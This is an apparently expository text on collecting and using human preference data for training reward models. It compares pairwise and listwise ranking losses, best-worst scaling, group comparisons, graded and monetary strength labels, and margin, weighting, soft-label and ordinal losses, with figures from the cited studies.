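$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i \succ j} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Here $i \succ j$ runs over the pairs in which the annotator ranked response $i$ above response $j$. All of a response's pairs now contribute to one update, and the model doesn't train on that response again during the pass. Dividing by the number of pairs also stops a list of nine responses from counting six times as much as a list of four. Ouyang and colleagues report much better accuracy on held-out data. Training also took less computation, because the model processed each response once instead of once per pair. One batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.

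### A ranking as a series of choices

Splitting a ranking into pairs lets developers keep the Bradley-Terry model, but there is also a model for the ranking as a whole. The *Plackett-Luce model* treats it as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of those left, and continues until only one remains. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is its reward. Multiplying the steps gives the probability of the ranking:

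$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{e^{r_k} + e^{r_{k+1}} + \dots + e^{r_K}}$$

With two responses there is only one step, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. The first factor alone models someone who picks a favourite without ranking the rest. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used this format in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper in which annotators chose the best of four texts. Each choice shows which text is preferred in three of the six possible pairs and provides at most 2 bits of information.

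If three of the egg answers have rewards of 2 for A, 1 for C and 0 for B, their values of $e^r$ are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The chance that A comes first is 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. The chance that C then beats B is 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. The ranking A, C, B therefore has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49.

Splitting the same ranking into pairs gives probabilities of 0.73 for A over C, 0.88 for A over B and 0.73 for C over B, which multiply to 0.47. This is close to the probability of the whole ranking, but it treats the three choices as independent. That leaves a 13% chance of a circular result, such as A over C, C over B and B over A, which no ranking can contain.

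The losses also push on the rewards differently. If all three rewards start at 0, the pairwise loss, before averaging, pushes the top response up by 1 and the bottom one down by 1, and leaves the middle one where it is because it won once and lost once. The Plackett-Luce loss pushes the top response up by 0.67, the middle one up by 0.17 and the bottom one down by 0.83.

Zhu and colleagues prove that modeling the full ranking and splitting it into pairs both recover the true rewards with enough data, if people rank as the Plackett-Luce model says. With enough data, the full ranking model also has lower variance, because splitting counts overlapping pairs as separate evidence. In tests on artificial rankings of 4 and 9 items, the full model had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with 9 items.

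For small samples, the error bound for the full model grows with the length of the list, while the bound for split pairs does not. Zhu and colleagues attribute this difference to a loose proof. In both bounds, the error shrinks with the number of rankings, so the 36 pairs from a list of nine don't count as 36 samples.

These results are reassuring about InstructGPT's method, but they don't show that switching to the full model would help in practice. The main theorems assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as if training changed only the last layer of the reward model. They also assume that annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model, which has the same amount of noise at every step of the ranking, whereas a tired annotator might choose the best response carefully and rush the rest.

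Responses sampled from one model are often near-duplicates, which causes another problem. Suppose people are split evenly between two responses, and a developer adds a close copy of the second. The Plackett-Luce model then predicts that each of the three will come first a third of the time. But people would probably still rank the first response top about half the time, and the two near-identical responses would share the other half.

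### Training directly on whole lists

Several methods train the assistant on ranked responses without first training a separate reward model. Instead of rewards, they use the probability the assistant assigns to each response. The best known is DPO (direct preference optimization), which normally learns from pairs of responses.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, built a version for longer lists called PRO. It applies the Plackett-Luce loss to the assistant's average log-probability per token, and adds a term that trains the assistant to imitate the top-ranked response. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Anthropic's comparisons. For lists of three, they added a response from another language model and had a reward model put the list in order, since sorting by hand would have been slow and expensive. A different reward model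 then graded the trained assistants on a 0–100 scale:

| Training data | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| Lists of three, with a response from Alpaca-7B | 59.3 | 58.7 |
| Lists of three, with a response from ChatGPT | 64.1 | 68.0 |

Both methods did better with three responses, but how much better depended heavily on where the third came from. PRO gained 3.4 points from an Alpaca response and 12.6 from a ChatGPT response. Some of the larger gain presumably comes from imitating ChatGPT, whose own responses scored 68.5, and has little to do with ranking. Song and colleagues tested the ranking loss more directly by keeping only its first step, so that the assistant learned which response was best but not how the others compared. This lowered both the reward and the overlap with reference responses.

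Liu and colleagues are less impressed by the Plackett-Luce loss. They borrowed a range of losses from research on search engines, where ranking documents for a query is an old problem, and tested them on summaries and dialogue. An 11-billion-parameter reward model labeled lists of eight responses, and a smaller language model learned from the lists. They report that PRO's loss was among the ineffective ones, and that the best was one they call LiPO-λ. It adds up the usual pairwise losses but gives each pair a weight:

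$$\Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

In this formula, $\tau_i$ is the rank the model in training currently gives response $i$, and $G_i = 2^{\psi_i} - 1$, where $\psi_i$ is the response's quality label between 0 and 1. A pair gets more weight when the labels are far apart and when swapping the two responses would change the top of the list. The Plackett-Luce loss uses only the order, so it treats labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. LiPO-λ gives the pair of best and worst responses about 50 times more weight in the first list than in the second, if their current ranks are the same in both lists.

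In the LiPO paper's test of list length, DPO and LiPO-λ both improved when lists had more than two responses, and LiPO-λ kept improving as lists grew. Using every pair in a list also worked better than drawing one pair at a time. But longer lists contain more responses to label, which a reward model can do at almost no cost. The results therefore don't show that a developer who pays annotators by the hour should buy rankings instead of pairs.

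Human rankings also lack the quality labels that LiPO-λ can use. Liu and colleagues did train on human rankings from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, and report that LiPO-λ again outperformed the other methods. To turn these rankings into labels, they assumed that the higher-ranked response in each pair would always win. Any list without ties therefore gets evenly spaced labels, whether the responses were close in quality or far apart.

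Later work on listwise losses is weak evidence about annotation for the same reason. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) reports better results than earlier pairwise and listwise methods, but despite the title, a reward model made the judgments. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) also relies on a reward model and lists this among its limitations. These experiments therefore don't test the main difficulty with asking people for long rankings, which is that people get tired and lose track of the responses.

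### Asking only for the best and the worst

In *best-worst scaling*, the annotator sees several items, usually four, and picks only the best and the worst. This avoids the hardest part of a ranking, which is ordering the items in between. If she picks A as best and D as worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. As *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains, this settles five of the six pairs and leaves only B against C, which is likely to be the closest comparison. Longer lists leave a larger share of pairs unsettled. With nine items, the two choices settle only 15 of the 36 pairs.

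Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with a rating scale on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Crowdworkers rated how positive or negative each term was on a 9-point scale, with twenty ratings per term. For best-worst scaling, crowdworkers saw sets of four terms and picked the most positive and the most negative. Each term appeared in eight sets, and ten people judged each set. A term's score was the percentage of times people picked it as most positive, minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative. Each method used about 64,000 labels.

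The researchers then split each collection of labels into random halves, calculated scores from each half and checked how well the two rankings matched. The average rank correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many labels to reach 0.95. The gap was much wider for difficult phrases, such as positive phrases containing a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlation was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. When the same worker rated a term twice, the two ratings differed 37% of the time.

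Counting labels overstates the advantage of best-worst scaling, though, because each label requires reading four terms. To reach a correlation of 0.95, best-worst scaling took three labels per term, or twelve readings, while the rating scale took ten labels and ten readings. The extra reading hardly matters for single words, which take longer to judge than to read, but best-worst scaling could lose its advantage when responses are several paragraphs long.

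The result for difficult phrases is more convincing. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard way to predict how reliability improves with more data, four times as many ratings would raise 0.17 to about 0.45, still well below 0.79. Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't measure time or mental effort, and model responses are much longer than anything in their study. Still, for lists of four, best-worst scaling looks like a sensible alternative to a full ranking, because it loses only about one of the 4.6 bits of information.

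### Comparing whole groups

Annotators can also compare groups of items instead of individual ones. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an interface for comparing groups of short videos of simulated robots. A program clusters similar movements and arranges them in a circular tree. The annotator picks two branches, watches the clips side by side, moves any that don't belong, and says which group is better. The program also suggests groups on which the current reward models disagree.

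Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning tried both this interface and ordinary pairwise comparison, with 21 minutes of judging in each. So that the researchers could count mistakes, they told participants to prefer the robot that moved further to the right and to use height as a tiebreaker. With the group interface, participants produced 86.7% more preferences on average, and their error rate was slightly lower, at 10.8% against 12.8%. The robots trained on these preferences earned 61% more reward on average, but with ten participants the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants found the group interface harder to use, and one who did very well with it called it "more cognitively demanding".

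The number of preferences depends on how the program converts a group judgment into pairs. A group of four judged against a group of three could give twelve pairs, but Kompatscher and colleagues drew only four, just enough to include every clip. When they used all the pairs, the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour. The extra comparisons did harm when the training treated them as new evidence, as happened with InstructGPT's shuffled pairs.

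Their simulations show more directly that pairs from group judgments can be worth less than separate ones. They replaced the annotators with a program that made noisy choices based on the true reward, and gave each method the same number of preferences. When the program compared groups chosen automatically, the robots scored −0.003 on a normalized scale, against 0.582 with ordinary pairs. When it chose groups to cover the full range from bad to good behaviour, the robots scored 0.920, though the lead over ordinary pairs wasn't statistically significant. Choosing informative comparisons seems to have mattered at least as much as making more of them.

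This is the closest thing to a controlled test of multi-item judgments with equal time, but its results may not apply to text. People can take in several short clips at a glance but have to read responses one by one. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 items per round and doubt that their display would scale to language models. Grouping could also hide errors. If a program clustered answer B with other three-paragraph explanations of how to boil an egg, an annotator who read only one or two of them could easily miss the claim about salt.

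## Can annotators say reliably how much better one response is?

A grade of preference strength, such as "much better", can mean that the difference in quality is large, that the annotator is sure of her choice, or that most people would choose the same way. Often all three are true, but in variations on the egg example only some of them are.

Suppose an annotator compares a response with a copy that contains one spelling mistake. The annotator is certain that the original is better, and nearly everyone would agree, but the difference hardly matters. Now suppose a user high in the mountains, where water boils at a lower temperature and eggs take longer to cook, asks how long to boil an egg. One response recommends six minutes and the other eight. The difference could determine whether the egg is edible, but an annotator who knows nothing about altitude can only guess which is better. Finally,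 suppose both responses give the right time, but one is full of egg puns. An annotator who hates puns may be certain that the plain response is much better, even though half of all users would pick the other one.

Stiennon and colleagues give a real example of annotators disagreeing. A woman wrote on Reddit that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress and might cry in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses, while the other was accurate but left out most of her worries. Four annotators chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

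### What the instructions ask for

Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to rate how certain they were of each choice on a 9-point scale. For each annotator, they worked out the confidence level above which the annotator's choices should match the researchers' 80% of the time. They compared reward models only on labels above that level. Low-confidence labels were less useful for training than high-confidence ones but still worth keeping.

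The guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference mostly define the ratings by the size of the difference between responses. Wang and colleagues told annotators to choose "slightly better" when both responses follow the instructions equally well and are equally correct, so that the difference is minor or a matter of taste. "Better" covers cases such as a clear winner over a response that is still appropriate. "Much better" applies when, for example, one response is correct and the other isn't.

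These rules give annotators more guidance than a general impression would, but "a matter of taste" describes how much people would disagree, not how much better one response is. The grade also depends on what the annotator notices. An annotator who misses response B's false claim about salt might choose "slightly better" when the rules point toward "much better".

### Do annotators agree on the grade?

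As in HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people graded each HelpSteer2-Preference pair from −3 to 3. Agreement rose as Wang and colleagues filtered the labels:

| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All raw labels | 0.489 |
| The three closest labels for each pair, minus the 10% of pairs where these still differed by more than 2 points | 0.843 |
| The same, minus the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to 0 | 0.878 |

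They call the raw figure moderate and conclude that it is hard to get annotators to agree on both which response is better and by how much. The later figures are much higher partly because the filters guarantee that the three remaining annotators all chose the same response. Labels on opposite sides of the scale can pass the 2-point limit only if they are all −1 or 1, and then their average rounds to 0, so the filters remove them.

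Suppose these annotators agreed on the winner but picked "slightly better", "better" or "much better" at random. The average squared difference between two labels would be 1.33 for the same pair and 9.33 for different pairs, so weighted kappa would be 1 − 1.33/9.33, or 0.86. It would be 0.77 if −1 and 1 counted as neighboring grades. Most of the 0.878 therefore reflects agreement on the winner, and we can learn little from it about whether people can grade strength.

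Even random labels would show high agreement after this filtering. If three annotators picked from the six grades at random, 28% of pairs would pass the 2-point limit, and those pairs would have a kappa of about 0.8. With five annotators, the limit can't remove anything, because at least three must choose the same response, and grades for the same response never differ by more than 2 points. The real labels are far from random, since random ones would have a raw kappa near 0. But even the raw kappa gives much more weight to disagreements about which response is better than to disagreements about how much better it is. A better test would compare grades only among annotators who chose the same response.

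The grades agree with the helpfulness scores. 58.0% of slight preferences come with a one-point difference in helpfulness, and 93.4% of the strongest preferences come with a difference of three or four points. Only 7.4% of pairs show no overall preference despite different scores. However, annotators scored both responses just before grading the pair, and someone who has just scored them 4 and 1 is unlikely to call the difference slight.

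For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report kappas, also after filtering, of 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for languages other than English. Kappa compares disagreement with the overall spread of the grades, and the multilingual grades cluster near the middle, so the multilingual kappa could be lower even if those annotators didn't disagree more. Multiplying one minus kappa by the variance of the grades gives a rough measure of disagreement, which is 0.41 for multilingual prompts and 0.43 for general ones.

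The grades in the other three groups peak around "better" on each side instead of in the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies supplying the annotators trained them differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection. Neither explanation fits all the data, because the company that supplied annotators for these three groups also supplied them for HelpSteer2-Preference, where grades cluster in the middle, and the coding prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones. Whatever the cause, developers should be careful about assuming that "better" means the same difference in quality in different batches of data.

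### Which improvements matter more?

A grade such as "much better" has no unit. An annotator might give it to both a corrected drug dose and a corrected recipe, and a developer couldn't tell from the grade which correction matters more. The problem is worse when annotators give no grade at all. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that if the only data are choices between responses to the same prompt, no training method can always find the model a developer would most prefer.

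Their proof needs only two prompts. Suppose Model 1 gives a better answer about a drug dose, Model 2 gives a better answer about boiling an egg, and they are otherwise identical. One developer runs a health service and the other runs a recipe app:

| | Value of Model 1's better drug answer | Value of Model 2's better egg answer | Model with the higher mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health service | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
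| Recipe app | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |

Both developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so their data are identical, with one win for each model. A method that uses only these wins must pick the same model for both developers, and it will be wrong for one of them even if the same comparisons are collected again.

The problem would disappear if one model could give the best answer to every prompt, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that training involves trade-offs. Of the 100 validation examples they tracked, 27 had a higher loss after DPO than before. Noisy labels or overfitting could explain some of these increases.

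The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a difference from how often people choose each response, but a minor flaw and a serious one can produce almost the same frequencies. For example, nearly everyone would reject either a spelling mistake or medical advice they recognize as dangerous, so the model assigns similar reward gaps to both. Whitfill and Slocum also object that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, which leaves no frequency to observe. This objection is weaker because a reward model learns from many similar pairs at once.

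### Asking for an amount of money

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much of a fixed budget, shared across all the prompts, they would pay to replace one response with a better one. A $5 improvement is worth five $1 improvements, whereas nobody knows how many slight improvements equal one large one. The researchers collected more than 25,000 of these judgments from five annotators, who reported that each judgment took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. The researchers then trained the assistant on the amounts with a variant of DPO.

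In their most direct test, annotators judged two models that differed on only three prompts. They chose between the responses, gave amounts, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favored the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts was right 92% of the time and training on choices 33%. Both methods counted as right if the annotator was indifferent.

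Whitfill and Slocum also trained full chatbots on the collected data. The two methods matched annotators' choices on held-out pairs about equally often (51.6% for training on amounts, 51.1% for training on choices). Weighting the pairs by the amounts widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. Training on amounts did worse on differences of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%, but the method is intended to allow this kind of loss. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares chatbots' responses with GPT-4's, the chatbot trained on amounts won 5.9% of comparisons and the one trained on choices won 3.8%.

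The gain was larger in a simulation where a reward model supplied the exact reward gaps. Training on these gaps gave a 50% higher average reward than training on choices. This shows the value of perfect strength labels, which people don't give.

The amounts depend on income, so a rich annotator might offer $10 for an improvement that a poor one values at $1. To correct for this, Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, much as Kreutzer and colleagues did with translation scores. But this also removes real differences, because an annotator who saw only trivial improvements ends up with the same spread as one who saw dangerous errors. The method also assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a given person, which seems reasonable for small sums.

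The annotators also never paid anything, and people often name higher prices when the money isn't real. The division would cancel out the exaggeration if an annotator doubled every amount, but not if she exaggerated only for improvements that sound important, such as safety fixes.

It's harder to tell how noisy the amounts are. The model trained on amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than the model trained on choices, which Whitfill and Slocum take as evidence of a real signal. But a model trained on pure noise would learn to predict gaps near zero, and it could still have less error than the model trained on choices, whose gaps are on an arbitrary scale. They also argue that Bradley-Terry must be wrong because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. But the logistic curve in Bradley-Terry describes the noise in choices, and the gaps across different pairs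 can follow any distribution.

Neither check compares different annotators' amounts for the same pair. The test with 401 cases is better evidence that the amounts contain useful information, but the same person gave both the amounts and the overall preference. The theorem is about the developer's priorities, so the test doesn't show that a developer can learn her own priorities from annotators' amounts.

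### Does a quick choice mean a strong preference?

People tend to choose faster when one option is clearly better, so response time might show how strong a preference is without an extra question. Researchers usually describe this with a *drift-diffusion model*. In this model, noisy evidence builds up toward A or B, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold. The average speed of the buildup equals the reward gap between the two. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a version that becomes the Bradley-Terry model if response times are ignored.

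*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that the times add information that choices lack. With its thresholds, which are half a unit from the starting point in each direction, the model implies

$$r_A - r_B = \frac{P(A \succ B) - \frac{1}{2}}{E[T]}$$

where $E[T]$ is the average response time. If the gap grows from 3 to 6, the chance of choosing A rises only from 95% to 99.8%, but the average time falls by 45%. Response times could therefore separate large gaps from very large ones, where the choices are nearly unanimous either way.

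*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on comparisons ranked from the strongest preference to the weakest. With simulated response times, the method matched a plain Bradley-Terry model using 61–83% of the data. But the researchers generated those times from the reward gaps, so the result doesn't show that people's response times reflect the strength of their preferences.

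They then tested three signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four of 227 crowdworkers judged each pair of responses. They trained each model 30 times and measured its accuracy on RewardBench 2. Ranking pairs by how many annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points over plain Bradley-Terry. Ranking by the annotators' own grades, "slight" or "clear", added 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Ranking by response time performed poorly, even though they compared times only within the same annotator and grouped responses by length.

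Agreement among annotators could have succeeded without measuring how much better one response is. When all four annotators agree, their choice is also more likely to be right, and RewardBench 2 tests only whether the better response gets the higher reward. The stated grades had only two levels, so they could rank pairs only coarsely. Measuring agreement is also expensive, because each pair needs several annotators. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs, although taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

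Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that response time failed because MultiPref's annotators also had to grade strength, judge separate qualities and justify their answers, all of which added to the recorded time. A simpler interface might give better results. But reading would still take up much of the time, and a quick choice doesn't always mean a large difference. An annotator can spot a spelling mistake in a second but might need several minutes to look up a dangerous drug dose.

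## How should strength of preference enter reward model training?

The plain Bradley-Terry loss uses only which response the annotator chose, so "slightly better" moves the rewards as much as "much better". A developer who wants the grades to affect training has to change the loss. The four main ways to do this can push the same pair of rewards in opposite directions.

In the formulas below, $\Delta$ is the reward gap $r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$, and $k$ is the grade, with 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

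### Four ways to change the loss

Meta put a *margin* inside the logistic function when it trained the reward models for Llama 2 in 2023:

$$\text{margin loss} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m_k)$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, a reward gap of 3 gives the same loss as a gap of 0 does without a margin.

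For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues moved the grade outside the logarithm, where it acts as a weight:

$$\text{scaled loss} = -k \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

This weighting is like sampling strongly graded pairs more often. One pair graded "much better" counts as much as three copies of the same pair graded "slightly better".

Apple's researchers turned each grade into a *soft label* in 2024. A soft label is a probability $p_k$ that the chosen response really is the better one:

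$$\text{soft-label loss} = -p_k \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p_k) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Typical values for four grades are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. The second term penalizes a gap that is too large, so the loss reaches its minimum where $\sigma(\Delta)$ equals $p_k$.

In all three methods the developer makes up the numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues learn them from the data with *ordinal regression*, an established statistical method for ordered categories such as "mild", "moderate" and "severe". They assume that an annotator perceives the reward gap with some noise and then reports whichever grade covers that value. Thresholds $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$ mark where one grade ends and the next begins:

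$$P(\text{grade } k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_k - \Delta)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and training adjusts the thresholds together with the rewards. Grades that favor the other response have thresholds below zero, which mirror the positive ones in the symmetric version of the model.

The top grade has no upper threshold, so its loss simplifies to $-\log \sigma(\Delta - \zeta_3)$, which is Meta's margin loss with a learned margin. The two methods differ on the lower grades. If the margins equal the thresholds, the margin loss for "slightly better" is the negative log of the probability that the grade is *at least* "slightly better". It doesn't account for the annotator's decision not to choose "much better", whereas the ordinal loss also penalizes a gap that is too large for the grade.

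### The same pair under each loss

Suppose the reward model scores response A 1 point above response B, and an annotator chooses A. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes on this gap, measured as the slope of the loss with its sign reversed, so a positive number means the loss widens the gap. The thresholds in the last row are invented, and the soft labels are the two ends of the typical range.

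| Loss | "Much better" | "Slightly better" | Gap at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.27 | 0.27 | none |
| Margins of 3 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | none |
| Weights of 3 and 1 | 0.81 | 0.27 | none |
| Soft labels of 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.08 | 2.94 and 0.62 |
| Ordinal, thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 | 0.88 | 0 | none for "much better", 1 for "slightly better" |

If the reward model gives response A a 73% chance of being preferred and the soft label for "slightly better" is 65%, training on that label brings the two rewards closer together, even though the annotator also chose A.

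Margins and weights have similar effects for "much better" at this gap, but not at others. If the model wrongly scores A 2 points below B, the margin loss pushes by 0.99 for "much better" and 0.95 for "slightly better". Its push can never exceed 1, so the grade hardly matters for pairs the model gets badly wrong. The scaled loss pushes by 2.64 and 0.88 for the same two grades. If the model correctly scores A 5 points above B, "much better" still pushes by 0.12 under the margin loss, but only 0.02 under the scaled loss. Scaling therefore concentrates training on the model's worst mistakes, and one careless "much better" for the wrong response can do up to three times as much damage as a careless "slightly better".

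The losses also give different results when annotators disagree. Suppose three annotators say A is much better and a fourth says B is slightly better. The plain loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1.1, where the chance of choosing A is 75%. With the numbers from the table, the gap is 1.4 for soft labels, 2.2 for weights and 3.7 for margins. A gap of 3.7 would normally mean that 98% of people choose A, so rewards trained with margins no longer predict how often people choose each response.

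### What each loss assumes about annotators

A strong preference rating can mean that the difference in quality is large, that the annotator is confident, or that most people would make the same choice. Each loss function fits some of these meanings better than others.

Margins treat the grade as the size of the difference, in units of reward that are the same for every prompt. Soft labels treat it as the share of people who would make the same choice, or equivalently as the chance that the annotator is right. If one copy of the egg answer has a single spelling mistake, an annotator who follows the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines would call the clean copy "slightly better", since the flaw is minor. A soft label of 0.65 then trains the model to predict that 35% of people would prefer the misspelled copy, when hardly anyone would, so a small margin fits better. For the answer full of egg puns,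 a soft label could fit better than a margin, because people disagree about puns.

Scaling requires little interpretation of the grade, only the assumption that strongly graded pairs should have more influence, either because their labels are more reliable or because mistakes on them are more serious. Both reasons are plausible, but neither implies a ratio of exactly three to one.

Ordinal regression assumes that the grade is a noisy measurement of the reward gap and that all annotators use the same thresholds. The symmetric version also assumes that "much better" means the same thing whichever response wins. This can fail only if grades depend on where the responses appear on the screen, because which response is called A is arbitrary and calling A better is the same judgment as calling B worse. That rules out the two possible causes that Afsharrad and colleagues suggest, which are loss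 aversion and greater caution about strongly endorsing a response than about strongly criticizing one.

### The case for soft labels

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives soft labels a theoretical basis. It converts each label into a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for "A is better" and 0.75 for "A is slightly better". The only assumption is that the average of these numbers equals the share of the population that prefers A.

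If 80% of people prefer A, plain choices meet this condition with 80% ones and 20% zeros, which average 0.8 and have a variance of 0.16. Grades could also meet it if 20% of annotators said "better" (scored 1) and 80% said "slightly better" (scored 0.75). The average would still be 0.8, but the variance would be only 0.01, so each label would be a much more precise estimate of the population's preference.

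Under this assumption, Liu and colleagues prove that grades and plain choices lead to the same reward model if data is unlimited. They also prove that when data is limited, grades give a Rademacher complexity that is no higher than with plain choices, and usually lower. Rademacher complexity measures how well a model can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a better guarantee that the model will work on new pairs.

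The assumption is strong, though. In the example, a fifth of the population prefers B, yet none of the annotators choose it. They can only produce such labels if they report what they think most people would choose rather than their own preference. Liu and colleagues accept this and propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. As support, they cite a 1907 article in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was off by one pound. But those people were all guessing the same physical quantity, and nobody has shown that annotators' guesses about public opinion on chatbot answers are right on average.

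Their experiments also take the assumption for granted. A 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied a preference probability for each pair, and the researchers drew labels from these probabilities so that the averages came out right. They then trained two small models five times on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 76.7% | 82.4% |
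| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a third level, a tie. Two further grades added 0.8 points for Llama and nothing for Gemma. On held-out pairs from the training data, the four kinds of label differed by less than a point. So finer levels soon stop helping, even with ideal grades, which human annotators don't give.

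### Margins or weights?

In Meta's own tests for Llama 2, the margin improved accuracy slightly, mostly on pairs where one response was clearly better. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank as the dataset grew. Its annotators still chose among four grades, but according to Liu and colleagues, Meta merged the top two and discarded pairs with the other two. Meta then used the grade only to decide whether to include a pair in the training data. This method uses strength more crudely than any of the four losses, and it discards labels that Meta had paid for.

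Removing the margin after collecting more data makes sense if the strength grades mostly make up for a shortage of comparisons. With enough pairs, a reward model can learn that large flaws matter more than small ones because people reject large flaws more consistently, except where nearly everyone rejects both kinds of flaw.

Wang and colleagues compared margins with weights on the 6,766 training pairs of HelpSteer2-Preference. They tuned the learning rate separately for each loss, so the larger steps that come with weights of 2 and 3 probably don't explain the results on RewardBench:

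| Loss | Overall | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.5% | 97.9% |
| Margins of 1, 2 and 3 | 91.5% | 98.0% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Weights of 1, 2 and 3 | 92.7% | 97.8% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 96.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that scaling uses the grades most effectively. They argue that the margin loss makes an extra assumption by requiring the gap to be at least as large as the margin. However, the overall score averages the four categories, and scaling scored highest in only one. Margins did best on chat and safety, while the loss that ignores the grades did best on mathematics and code.

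The order was similar when they started from their regression model, which already scored 93.0%. Further training with the plain loss lowered this to 92.7%, margins left it unchanged, and weights raised it to 93.7%. Weights did best in both comparisons, which strengthens the case for them, but both comparisons used the same dataset and benchmark. The margins of 3, 2 and 1 were also only one possible choice, and smaller ones might have done better.

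Fixed values for each grade of preference strength also work poorly across different groups of annotators. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that annotators expressed stronger preferences on general prompts than on multilingual ones, so weights of 1, 2 and 3 would give each general pair more influence on average. That would be a mistake if the difference arose only because the two annotation companies trained their annotators differently. Learned thresholds could correct for this, but only if each company had its own set.

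### Do learned thresholds work better?

Afsharrad and colleagues compared margins, weights and soft labels with three ordinal methods. Two of these use the grade probabilities above, with symmetric and with independent thresholds. The third is an *all-threshold loss*, which adds a penalty for every threshold that has the gap on the wrong side. They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench. This gives twelve settings, and the table shows the average of the paper's results over them:

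| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Settings with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | 62.8% | 75.4% | 1 |
| Weights | 62.0% | 76.8% | 2 |
| Soft labels | 59.9% | 73.8% | 1 |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 63.8% | 78.5% | 7 |
| Ordinal, independent thresholds | 60.1% | 75.1% | 0 |
| Ordinal, all-threshold loss | 60.7% | 75.3% | 1 |

The symmetric model does best, with seven wins out of twelve and a lead of about 1 to 2 points over the next best method on each benchmark. The other two ordinal methods do no better than margins or weights, so learning thresholds isn't enough to explain the result, and the symmetry assumption seems to matter as much. There may be a simpler explanation for the all-threshold loss. As printed, its formula sets the same target for "equal" and "slightly better", and never pushes a "much better" past the top threshold. This is probably a notation error, but it would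 hurt the method if the code contained it too.

These results contradict the finding that scaling beats margins. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and HelpSteer2, margins scored 80.2% on RewardBench to scaling's 75.7%, and 65.7% on RM-Bench to scaling's 62.1%. With the same model and HelpSteer3, scaling scored higher on both benchmarks. Margins beat scaling in five of the twelve settings, so these results don't show that either method is generally better.

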